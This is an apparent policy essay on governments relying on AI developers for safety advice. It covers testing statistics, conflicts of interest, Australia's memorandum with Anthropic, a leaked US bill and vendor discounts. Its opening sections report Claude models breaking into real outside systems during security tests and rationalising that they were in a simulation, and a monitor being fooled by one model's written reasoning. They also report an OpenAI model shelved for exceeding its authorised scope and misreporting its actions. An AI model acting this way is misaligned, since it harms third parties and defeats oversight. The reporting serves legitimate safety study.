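In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic searched its own records, and on 30 July its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic urged other laboratories to look for similar cases.

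In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, in which it was frank about the gaps in its practice. Its first search had missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident. Its audits before release had given no sign of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When Anthropic later tried one type of monitor on the records, it missed the worst incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught that incident.

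Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were interpreting the evidence in ways that let them carry on, and that they had behaved recklessly. It regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Anthropic had also given the milder explanation in a letter to Congress, which it later had to correct, even though it had the best access to the evidence. Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled this better. An official briefed in August would probably have thought that the problem was network settings.

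Government testers have had the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents, had gone beyond the scope of a test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is. The institute is among the world's most experienced public testers, so a newer public tester that learned its methods from firms should expect accidents too.

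OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the practice, because it followed from tests that found a problem before release. The model was due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within its authorised scope and of accurately reporting what it had done. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards.

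Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for this but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide. A government would also have difficulty making the same decision about another model, because the categories in OpenAI's framework cover what a model can do, while these two tests concerned how it behaved. The government would need to know how bad a score must be to stop a release, and it couldn't get that from the framework's thresholds.

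### What a ministry could use

The general method is the easiest part to pass on. Before anyone ran a test, a health ministry could decide what result would stop its patient helpline from launching. It could have testers try hard to make the system fail, set out its reasons for launching claim by claim, and say which claims it was least sure of. These habits would still be useful if the ministry changed suppliers.

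None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems the model was allowed to touch, and nobody had made sure that the test environment was isolated. A ministry can fix both problems in its own tests without advanced science. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* in August 2026, and has since tightened its monitoring and set requirements for outside partners who run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Officials could ask any contractor for the same measures.

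Findings about a firm's models are useful for a shorter time. When Anthropic recreated part of the worst incident as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models roughly 30%. A government that learned only the first figure would have been badly out of date about the newer models and would have known nothing about OpenAI's models.

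The firm may know very little about the place where a ministry will use its system. Anthropic can't tell the ministry which local phrases mean chest pain, what the law allows an unlicensed adviser to say about medicines, or whether a nurse is on duty at night. The ministry employs or can find doctors, lawyers and phone staff who know these things.

The frameworks also don't cover most of what a ministry worries about. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, and handles other concerns in its usage policy and other research. A helpline that gave a few hundred patients the wrong dose would not cross any of its four thresholds. The company says that risk governance should be "exportable", but it has mainly hoped that other AI companies would draw on its example. A ministry that copied the thresholds along with the method would be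 well prepared for a bioweapons plot but poorly prepared for errors like the helpline's.

### What 300 clean tests can show

Suppose a firm tells the ministry that its model answered 300 patients' questions in English and doctors judged every answer safe. How much does that prove?

If a model's true rate of unsafe answers is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of getting 300 safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A model with a 1% rate would pass all 300 tests about 4.9% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests, here 3/300, gives a quick estimate of this bound.

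If a popular service answers a million questions, a 1% bound allows up to 10,000 unsafe answers. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show it. To bring the bound down to ten unsafe answers in a million, the firm would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

The bound also depends on how the firm chose its questions. If the 300 were 30 questions, each worded ten ways, the answers to the ten versions of a question would tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the firm has only 30 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 10%.

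If the million questions arrive in Swahili and all the tests were in English, the 1% bound doesn't apply, because it covers only questions like those in the test. The model might do just as well in Swahili, or it might miss a common way of describing a stroke and fail thousands of times in the same way. Statistically, the English results are consistent with any number of unsafe answers from none to a million. Knowing how the model learned Swahili might justify a better guess, but that argument would need its own evidence. The ministry could restore the bound with 300 new questions written by Swahili speakers, preferably the kind of people who will use the service.

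Bad results have the same limitation. Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, about a fifth, but the British testers had switched off its cyber safeguards and set it a hacking task, so that rate can't be applied to its ordinary work. Anthropic itself says that designing alignment tests that are representative of how a model behaves in use is an open research problem. If models can tell when someone is testing them, even questions copied from real patients may not be realistic enough to show how they behave in use.

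### What only the firms have

Firms can partly make up for the limits of tests with records of what happens after release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities where it thought this appropriate. A government would struggle to collect such cases itself, because the attempts took place on Anthropic's systems and many victims would never know that an AI model was involved.

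The searches after the July incidents also depended on records and computing power that few ministries have. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial pass had flagged. It found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. Governments can learn from a firm's experience of running a search on that scale, including the embarrassing discovery of what the first search had missed.

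Some companies publish more of their failures than they have to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses admissions in Anthropic's August report, including a case of unrestricted, unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies a gap in the classifiers against chemical and biological misuse that went unnoticed for eleven months. A health ministry could learn a lot from that gap, starting with the need to make someone responsible for checking that the filters work. Such disclosures make Anthropic look careless beside a competitor that says nothing, which is a good reason for governments not to punish firms merely for making them.

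A ministry may not want a foreign firm to keep records of its patients' questions, even if they are useful for safety. Anthropic acknowledges that it needs to see what customers do with its models to catch misuse, but that some customers insist it store nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes keeping the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. The company developed the system with more than 100 customers, some in the public sector, and planned to introduce it in phases from late 2026.

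If the ministry controlled its helpline's records, it could also use them to answer the question that the English tests left open. Each month it could pick 300 Swahili conversations at random, with whatever privacy protections the law requires, and have Swahili-speaking nurses mark the helpline's answers.

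## How can a firm's interests shape the help it gives?

If nurses marked a random sample of the helpline's conversations, the health ministry would have evidence that its supplier hadn't selected. Until then, most of what the ministry knew about the system would have come from the supplier, which had something to gain from the ministry's conclusions.

A technology firm that advises a government may also want to sell to it. The firm may be subject to that government's rules, hold evidence that officials need, and compete with smaller firms that the rules would hit harder. Large AI developers are often in all of these positions at once, and each can distort their advice differently.

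### Four conflicts of interest

A developer that advises the ministry on making the helpline safe knows a lot about filters, monitoring and test sets, and its advice on them may be excellent. But it is less likely to suggest hiring twelve more nurses, or using a simple decision tree that can't improvise. When an adviser is also a seller, its interest mostly affects which options the ministry considers before anyone compares products. It may also affect the tender later, because if the ministry asks bidders for every safeguard the adviser described, in the adviser's own terms, a competitor with an equally good but different design starts at a disadvantage.

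A firm has reasons to prefer some kinds of rules to others when it will have to obey them. The ministry could require suppliers to write a safety plan and follow it, or it could set a maximum rate of dangerous answers and shut down any service that exceeded it. Big developers already write safety plans, so the first rule would add little to their work. They could honestly argue for it on the grounds that nobody yet measures the rate of dangerous answers well, least of all in Swahili, but they would also gain the most if nobody measured it.

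The firm also holds most of the evidence and decides how much of it to share. Suppose it has run eight studies of its model's medical advice, and the model is mediocre enough that each study had an even chance of a favourable result. The probability that at least three were favourable is 219/256, or about 86%, so the firm could usually hand over three genuine, favourable studies whatever the others found. It might do this without meaning to mislead, because a bad result usually leads to a fix and new tests, and the old study looks out of date by the time the ministry asks. The ministry would learn more by asking how many studies there were, or by agreeing before a study starts that it will see the result. Some firms also have a say over what outside evaluators may publish, so the problem extends to evidence the firms did not produce.

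An incumbent that helps write standards has an advantage over its rivals, because meeting a standard often costs a small company about as much as it costs a large one. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of it, and one with $20 million spends half. A large firm can therefore gain from a rule that raises its own costs. A rule can also favor one way of releasing models. A duty to monitor every use of a model after release suits a company that runs its models on its own servers, but a company that lets people download the weights can't comply. The duty may still be right, because downloaded models are harder to monitor, so a reader can't tell from the rule alone whether the people who wrote it cared more about safety or about their competitors.

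These conflicts can arise without anyone lying. People who think their employer's safety methods are poor tend to leave, so the staff a firm sends to brief a ministry mostly believe in what they teach. They know their own methods in detail and their rivals' mainly from publications, so they take their examples from their own firm's work. Officials contribute to the problem by calling the people who answer quickly and explain things well. After months of helpful calls, it feels rude to treat those people as an interested party. A company's sincerity is therefore a weak safeguard, and may even make officials less careful.

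A firm doesn't always benefit from weak rules. A seller loses business if its product injures patients, and a developer that fears careless competitors may want stricter rules than the government does. An official who has identified a conflict of interest knows where to check the advice, but doesn't yet know whether it is wrong, or in which direction.

### What the research on capture can establish

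Regulatory capture is a more serious charge than conflict of interest. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how it might happen in American AI policy. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13, and academic capture, for instance through research funding, in 10. Nine interviews covered information management, in which firms control what policymakers learn. Media capture came up in seven, as did "cultural capture through status", in which officials defer to people they look up to.

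Briefings and training for officials could give a company influence through several of these channels without any lobbying. When a company teaches a ministry what AI risk consists of, it helps set an agenda, and it usually has more prestige than the officials it is teaching.

The counts show how many of the 17 experts mentioned a channel, not how often firms use it or how well it works. The experts also come from the same policy world and may share mistaken impressions. The interviews are more useful as a list of channels to investigate. They also add other concerns to the fear, common in 2023, that big firms would welcome heavy rules to crush small ones. These experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that gave some goals too much priority over others.

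A firm can control a regulator's view by withholding information, but also by supplying too much of it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this excess can let parties dominate American rulemaking. The law does little to limit what they submit, and it gives them good reasons to put everything on the record in case the rule ends up in court. Agency staff then struggle to keep up with the technical detail, and groups with less money drop out because they can't afford to follow it, until only insiders understand the decision.

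Wagner's article is a legal analysis of rulemaking in general, so it isn't evidence of what AI companies do, but it does show why disclosure may not be enough. If a ministry demanded all eight medical studies and received 6,000 pages of logs, it might learn less than it would have from a fair summary, unless it had someone who could understand the logs.

Safety work can itself serve a firm's interest in avoiding regulation, Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. Federated learning, for example, trains a model without collecting the raw data in one place. A company can present this as a gain for privacy while also using it to put its data operations outside existing rules. Evaluations and alignment techniques can direct regulators' attention to voluntary standards that the industry controls. Yew and Judge examine how these technologies can help a company legally and how companies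 present them. They don't show that any government dropped a rule because a firm had a good testing programme, and a test that helps a firm argue against a law may still find real dangers.

Learning whether a particular agreement changed a policy would require the drafts and the messages between the firm and the government. Australia has released some of these for its agreement with Anthropic.

### Australia's agreement with Anthropic

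Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the memorandum in Canberra on 1 April 2026, at a meeting with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. It was the first agreement under Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025. The text published by the Australian Government has one clause providing for technical exchanges with safety and security institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, and another that mentions safety research with universities. Most of the rest concerns economic data, energy, data centres, start-ups, skills and the public service. The two sides are also to forecast how much infrastructure frontier AI will need in Australia and the region, so Anthropic would be helping to estimate demand for something it wants to build.

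Anthropic promised more in its announcement, including to conduct joint safety and security evaluations and to share its findings on new capabilities and risks. The memorandum does not explicitly include either promise.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released emails and briefs about the negotiations under freedom-of-information law. The department's brief for the ministers who were to join Albanese, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), listed three aims: to encourage Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia "in line with our national interest", to recognise the signing, and to stress the importance of managing AI's impact on the economy and society. Officials suggested telling Amodei that Australia was "a great place for Anthropic to invest", with renewable energy, land and talent. Safety appeared in the suggested messages, between investment and research,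 but was not among the aims.

The department had also drawn up an agenda for a one-hour technical discussion of AI safety with Anthropic. The first substantive item, allotted 15 minutes, covered the company's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy and with Constitutional AI, its method of training models on written principles. It also covered Anthropic's approach to misuse testing, assurance and monitoring after release. The second item, also 15 minutes, covered how Anthropic supports governments on "safe adoption and regulatory readiness" and how to report a crisis that threatened public safety. The department withheld the third item.

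This material was useful for a new safety institute, and fifteen minutes is too short to instil a firm's views in anyone. But the visible items all cover one developer's methods and services, and none is set aside for criticism of them. "Regulatory readiness" is also an odd subject for Anthropic to teach, because the firm would have a stake in it whether the term meant preparing agencies to regulate AI or to comply with rules on it.

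#### How the text came about

On the evening of Tuesday 3 February 2026, an industry department official asked other departments to send any objections to the final drafts by close of business that Thursday, according to emails released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026). The deadline was tight, but the departments had seen earlier drafts the year before, and the official called the later changes minor. On Friday the government's negotiator wrote to Anthropic that "we have accepted your changes with only two minor exceptions".

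That sentence shows only that Anthropic proposed changes to the memorandum and got nearly all of them, which may be less troubling than it sounds. Both sides normally edit a memorandum, since it is a joint statement. The released papers don't include the marked-up draft, so the changes may have been anything from correcting the name of Anthropic's Economic Index to removing an obligation the company disliked.

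The same message also suggests that the company wasn't simply pushing itself on the government. The negotiator said her side was "testing" an additional clause, 5.3, and asked what Anthropic thought. In the final text, clause 5.3 covers working with the public service, including finding practical ways to support its adoption of AI. The government put forward this clause, the one most likely to lead to sales, though someone at Anthropic may have raised the idea earlier.

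The previous December, a minister's adviser had sent Anthropic a different document, the National AI Plan, under embargo a day before publication, "for awareness". Governments often do this for organisations they expect to comment. A day's notice gave Anthropic time to prepare a response but probably no chance to change the plan. The emails don't show whether its competitors also received an early copy.

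#### The other talks

While they were settling the memorandum, the two sides were also discussing matters in which Anthropic had more money at stake. On 11 February the negotiator told the company that there would be meetings in the coming weeks on the role of the AI Safety Institute and on "investment barriers and opportunities ahead of receiving your paper". The paper presumably gave Anthropic's view of the barriers to investment.

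The next subject was a set of expectations the government was writing for companies that build data centres, covering how such investment should serve the national interest. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) recorded that it had consulted Anthropic on them. On 10 March the senior official in charge of the talks asked Anthropic to discuss how the memorandum could recognise the expectations. At a meeting on 12 March his side promised the company a draft copy. The government released the expectations on 23 March, and nine days later Anthropic promised in the memorandum to follow them.

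So Anthropic was consulted on rules it then agreed to obey. Governments ordinarily consult companies that might build data centres, and without this the expectations might have been unworkable. The government also benefited from discussing both subjects, because the memorandum gave it a public promise on land, energy and other matters that it could later hold the company to.

On 4 March Anthropic asked ministerial staff for a call to "walk through our thinking on other issues related to model training". An adviser suggested using part of the memorandum meeting on 12 March, and the company agreed. Nobody in the released emails says what the issues were. They may have concerned copyright, since developers train models on other people's writing and the ministers' brief had a section on copyright and AI. Anthropic had also said it would bring copyright specialists to Canberra, and it listed model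 training separately from its talks with the infrastructure team. If this inference is right, the company used part of a meeting about a cooperation agreement to press its case on a law that affects its costs.

#### What the department withheld

The notes of the 12 March meeting would help, but the department blacked out nearly everything in them except the promise to send the draft. It also withheld the "sensitivities" section of the ministers' brief and a two-page paper on how the agreement would work in practice. The released documents contain no readable copy of the confidentiality deed that officials sent Anthropic with an updated memorandum on 13 March. More than a dozen pages of one 43-page release are blank apart from headings and the number of the legal exemption.

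Those numbers partly indicate the reasons. The department withheld the third item on the safety agenda on national security grounds, and the sensitivities section to protect international relations. Elsewhere it cited information given in confidence, business information and officials' deliberations. These are all normal grounds, and a blacked-out page isn't evidence of a bad bargain. The Department of Home Affairs had sent both departments points on national security before the signing. Those points are also withheld, so the public can't tell whether they were warnings or routine background.

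The papers show an overlap of interests. The department that wanted Anthropic's investment also houses the AI Safety Institute, and the manager of the AI Investment Section was the contact for a brief to the department's top official on the memorandum. A civil servant in that position might hesitate to ask hard questions about a company's safety record in the week its chief executive was due to visit, but no released message shows anyone hesitating. The papers also contain no promise of softer regulation, no favour in a tender, no grant to Anthropic, and no proof that the arrangement harmed anyone.

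#### The protections and the critics

Australia's memorandum with Anthropic has several protections against favouritism. It has no legal effect, so Australia can withdraw. It gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. The neutrality clause in Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind is narrower, covering only competitions for contracts. Australia can make similar arrangements with other companies and has not committed to any future ones. It has published the full text.

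These terms deal well with open favours but do less about influence on what officials know and expect. An official who had learned about assurance mainly from Anthropic could write a tender in neutral terms and still require what Anthropic does. The British text at least states an intention to avoid organisational conflicts of interest in later purchases, but the Australian one has no such clause and no end date. Anyone can read the agreement, but the public learned how the two sides had negotiated it only because people asked for the papers.

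The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that arrangements like the one the government signed with Anthropic will encourage responsible development, attract investment and improve safety. It also hopes that working with Anthropic will give Australia opportunities to influence how AI develops globally. Australia has few other ways to do that because it has no frontier developer of its own. Australians are also among the heaviest users of Anthropic's models per person.

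Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Wong and Shteyman in *'Better world': inside Australia's pact with AI giant* that it "won't be good enough just to ensure that the Anthropic models are safe", because Australians also use models from Google, OpenAI and others. He wanted real public funding for AI rather than reliance on a non-binding memorandum. The government says it is open to agreements with other leading firms, which partly answers his first point. More agreements would let officials compare several companies' methods, but they wouldn't give the AI Safety Institute more staff to do this, so his point about funding is stronger.

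### Two American cases

In the United States, firms have come closer to writing the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to the summary in Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

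Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would examine the developers and their models. The developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend its development or use.

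Anthropic would have been subject to this law, and the draft included several things a regulated company might want, such as a high bar for intervention. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Hashim argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, and that it read as though business interests had outweighed safety concerns.

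Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave a different account, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill, so Anthropic drafted one, taking the damage threshold from Californian law, and shared it with a few congressional offices. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the legal standard shouldn't be so strict that nobody ever uses the power. He also said the draft would leave the government's other national security powers in place, which appears to conflict with the ban on other agencies that Reuters describes.

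Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to stop a model before arguing the case, because some AI accidents can't be undone. He also pointed out that the evaluator, chosen by the developer, would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If so, Anthropic's draft would let a developer choose who provides the main evidence in any case for suspending its own model.

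A leaked draft of Anthropic's AI safety bill allows a rare comparison between the company's public principles and its private drafting on state law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that any federal override of state AI laws should be "surgical". After the leak, Cimino said the company would rewrite that part of the draft to match its framework better and to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes safety advocates as "viscerally angry". Their anger apparently had some effect, but they could object to the wording only because someone had given the text to the press.

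Anthropic may have drafted the text badly, or offered what it thought Congress would pass. Its public framework would go beyond existing Californian and New York law by requiring regular risk reports and outside evaluation, which no company would propose if it wanted only to avoid regulation. The draft is good evidence that a regulated firm supplied lawmakers with ready-made legal text, but not of capture, since Congress has not adopted it.

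#### Confidential talks at the White House

Two months earlier, on 4 August, White House staff had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to go over the administration's new voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies taking part would see the details, leaving other developers, researchers and allied governments without that information. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies present had agreed to this arrangement. Reports suggested that the framework covered closed models that were "state-of-the-art" and posed national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined either term.

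The companies in these talks were also government suppliers, and Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that they were pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing". Nobody outside the talks can say which of these ideas, if any, the administration adopted. Axios described the framework as already complete when staff went over it with industry, so the meeting on 4 August is stronger evidence that the firms had privileged access than that they wrote the framework.

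Access to the review rules is valuable because a developer that has read them can prepare its next model without guessing what they require. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that more than 25 organisations from left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenched the biggest laboratories. Smaller and open-source companies had mostly been left out of previews of the framework.

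It isn't clear that the framework's contents also favour the big firms. Nolan's sources believed that it leaves out open-weight models, whose developers would then have fewer obligations and might catch up faster. But those developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Nvidia, whose chief executive champions open-source AI, attended the meetings, so that side of the industry had at least one powerful advocate there.

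A column in Semafor suggested a less sinister reason for the secrecy, which is that the government doesn't yet have much of a method to hide. But a government without its own method depends more on the firms that have one. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that on 30 September the administration settled on self-regulation for the time being. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls.

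## What does free or discounted help cost?

Four of the six companies that signed the September plan had already offered AI to federal agencies for a dollar or less. Under deals from 2025, an agency could get OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Anthropic charged $1 for Claude. ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost agencies $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users saved $190,999.

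An agency that accepts free or discounted help may still pay for usage, and it usually spends staff time checking the product and connecting it to its own systems. It also gives the supplier access to some of its data and trains people on one product. If it later switches to another supplier, it has to repeat much of this work and spending.

### The offers in late 2026

OpenAI's $1 deal expired on 30 September 2026, MeriTalk reports. Its replacement is an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. Under the new terms, set out in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the licence, normally $15 per user per month, is free, and customers pay half price for usage, with no minimum. About 23 million public employees are eligible. OpenAI also promises training, usage estimates and spending controls, and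 gives verified government bodies half-price access to Daybreak Blue, its service for people who defend computer systems.

Anthropic's new federal terms, announced on 27 October in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), take 40% off Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and use through its programming interface. California made its own deal in June, described in *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (Governor of California, 2026). The state's agencies pay half price per user and get free training and technical help from Anthropic's developers. The two discounts aren't directly comparable, because the federal one applies to use rather than to the price per user.

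| Offer | Price | Who can buy | End date | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and GSA | No licence fee; 50% off usage; no minimum | Federal, state, local and tribal governments | 31 December 2028 | Not stated |
| Anthropic and GSA | 40% off usage; no minimum | Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic and California | 50% off each seat; free training and technical help | State agencies, cities and counties | Not stated | Not stated |

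OpenAI's customers have 27 months of predictable discounts. Customers on the older deals have had less notice of price changes, which makes budgeting hard. The reseller Carahsoft told agencies that both the $1 offer for Claude and their access to it would expire after 10 August 2026. The price lasted beyond that date, and in September a website update extended it by one more month, to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Google's 47-cent price expired on 15 November, and the company then extended it again (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

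A discount saves money only if the agency would have bought the product at full price, and many agencies took these AI tools because they were nearly free. Even so, governments and suppliers both describe these deals as savings. GSA puts the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each of the some 3.5 million federal employees given access. Anthropic says its new discounts will save the government an estimated $1 billion.

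### What the invoice leaves out

Under the newer offers, suppliers charge mainly for usage, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A short question uses few tokens, but an agent that spends an hour rewriting old software can use millions. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites the analyst firm Gartner, which warns that costs are hard to predict because suppliers don't explain clearly how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, adds that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill.

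A department with 10,000 users on OpenAI's terms would save $1.8 million a year in licence fees ($15 × 12 × 10,000), assuming it would otherwise have paid them. If 9,500 of the users each ran up $5 a month in usage charges at the discounted rate, and 500 programmers and analysts each ran up $400, the department would pay $247,500 a month, or $2.97 million a year. The programmers and analysts, 5% of the users, would account for four-fifths of that. These usage figures are invented, but they follow the pattern Woo describes. If OpenAI returned to its present list prices in January 2029, the same usage would cost $5.94 million a year, or $7.74 million with the licence fees.

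That spending might be worthwhile. Anthropic reports that in a four-week pilot in Utah, 71% of participants said they had saved at least 20 hours. The 500 heavy users may be the people who benefit most, so strictly capping their use could lose more than it saves. But the bill grows with use. By Anthropic's count, Claude's use in federal civilian agencies has risen about 20-fold in a year. At constant prices, 20 times the use with a 40% discount costs 12 times the original full-price bill. GSA, quoted by ProPublica, warns agencies that "usage costs can grow quickly" and advises them to set limits.

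The cost of staff time is easy to overlook because it appears in the department's payroll. If the health ministry from the earlier examples took a free model for its helpline, its own staff would still have to do the privacy review, connect the model to the phone system and the nurses' rota, and deal with complaints. Free engineers from the supplier would make this cheaper at first, but once they left, the ministry would have to maintain what they had built.

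The ministry would also send its patients' questions to the supplier. OpenAI promises not to train its models on ChatGPT Enterprise customers' inputs or outputs. Officials would still want to know who can read the records, how long the supplier keeps them, and whether the ministry can export them in a usable form if it stops using the service.

When a customer leaves a vendor, training on that vendor's product loses some of its value, and free credits lose all of theirs. This makes the credits similar to *tied aid*, which the recipient must spend on goods or services from the donor's country.

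Safety evidence is also hard to transfer to a new supplier. The nurses' marks on the helpline's Swahili conversations wouldn't apply to a rival's model, even one that worked with the same software, so changing suppliers would mean paying the nurses to start again. The ministry would have to repeat some of this work anyway whenever its supplier updated the model. Carahsoft promised agencies "continuous updates" in its terms, which most customers would welcome, but each update makes the old test results less reliable. A ministry that keeps its own questions and marking scheme can test the next version more cheaply, and can use them on a competitor's model too.

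### What a supplier could charge

*Lock-in* is a customer's dependence on one supplier because leaving would cost more than staying on worse terms. Suppose that moving the department's 10,000 users to an equally good rival would cost $600 each, or $6 million. That would cover new connections, retraining, new safety tests and a few months of running both systems. The $600 is illustrative, and the cost might be far lower for a department that only used a chatbot to draft letters, or far higher for one that had built its case files around a model.

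Switching would cost the department $600 per user, so if it looks three years ahead, its supplier can charge up to $200 per user per year more than the rival before switching would save the department money. (This treats future money as worth the same as money today.) For 10,000 users, the extra charge is $2 million a year, slightly more than the annual value of the licence that OpenAI waives. Over 27 months, the waived licence is worth $405 per user. A supplier could therefore give it away, recover $600 per user later, and come out ahead on those two items, though it would also have given up half its usage charges.

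The limit is the cost of leaving divided by the number of years the customer considers. Over five years it falls to $120 a year. An official who has to justify a move within a single budget year would accept an extra $600, so governments that plan one year at a time are easier to lock in. A rival can lower the limit by paying for part of the move, so free help can weaken lock-in as well as create it. If the rival sent free consultants who did half the work, leaving would cost the department only $300 per user, and over three years its present supplier could add only $100 a year.

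### Microsoft's free security upgrades

The closest documented precedent is an offer Microsoft made to the US government in 2021. ProPublica investigated the offer in November 2024 and interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on it. As with the AI offers, the government had asked for help with a danger, and the company that helped also sold the remedy.

Hackers linked to Russia, China and Iran had been breaking into federal systems. In the worst of these attacks, SolarWinds, Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from agencies including the National Nuclear Security Administration. Microsoft reserved its advanced security tools for its most expensive government licence, the G5. Many federal employees had the G3, and the G5's retail price was nearly 60% higher. Microsoft's salespeople had pushed the G5 for years, but officials balked at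 the cost, partly because they already bought some of the same protection from other companies.

The White House wanted Microsoft to include the advanced tools in the licences agencies already had. An executive told ProPublica that giving them away permanently was a "nonstarter" inside the company. Instead, at a summit in August 2021, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. Agencies could have the G5 security features free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them.

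The consultants mattered as much as the software. Earlier that year, Microsoft had offered agencies a free trial of a single security tool, but fewer had taken it up than the company hoped. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesman, said people don't necessarily use a free product, because installing it and retraining staff is a nuisance. This time, under one proposal that ProPublica reviewed, Microsoft's consultants would have desks, phones and network access inside the agencies so they could set up the products and teach employees to use them. Former salespeople said this would make the upgrades "sticky". A Microsoft vice president asked his staff to forecast which Defense Department customers would pay for the G5 after the free period ended.

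According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that had accepted the offer, including all the military branches, upgraded and began paying when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Sondhi said many civilian agencies did the same. The salespeople expected the upgrades to increase use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which charges by the amount of storage and computing used. They also advised agencies to drop competitors' security products, which the G5 had made redundant. Executives at two of those competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, said they lost federal business.

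Sondhi now works for Trellix, and most of the other former employees spoke anonymously, so their account of Microsoft's motives deserves some caution. The outcome is less disputed. The Defense Department called the upgrade "crucial" to its security goals and said it had tested several vendors' products first, but wouldn't say which.

#### Gifts and competition

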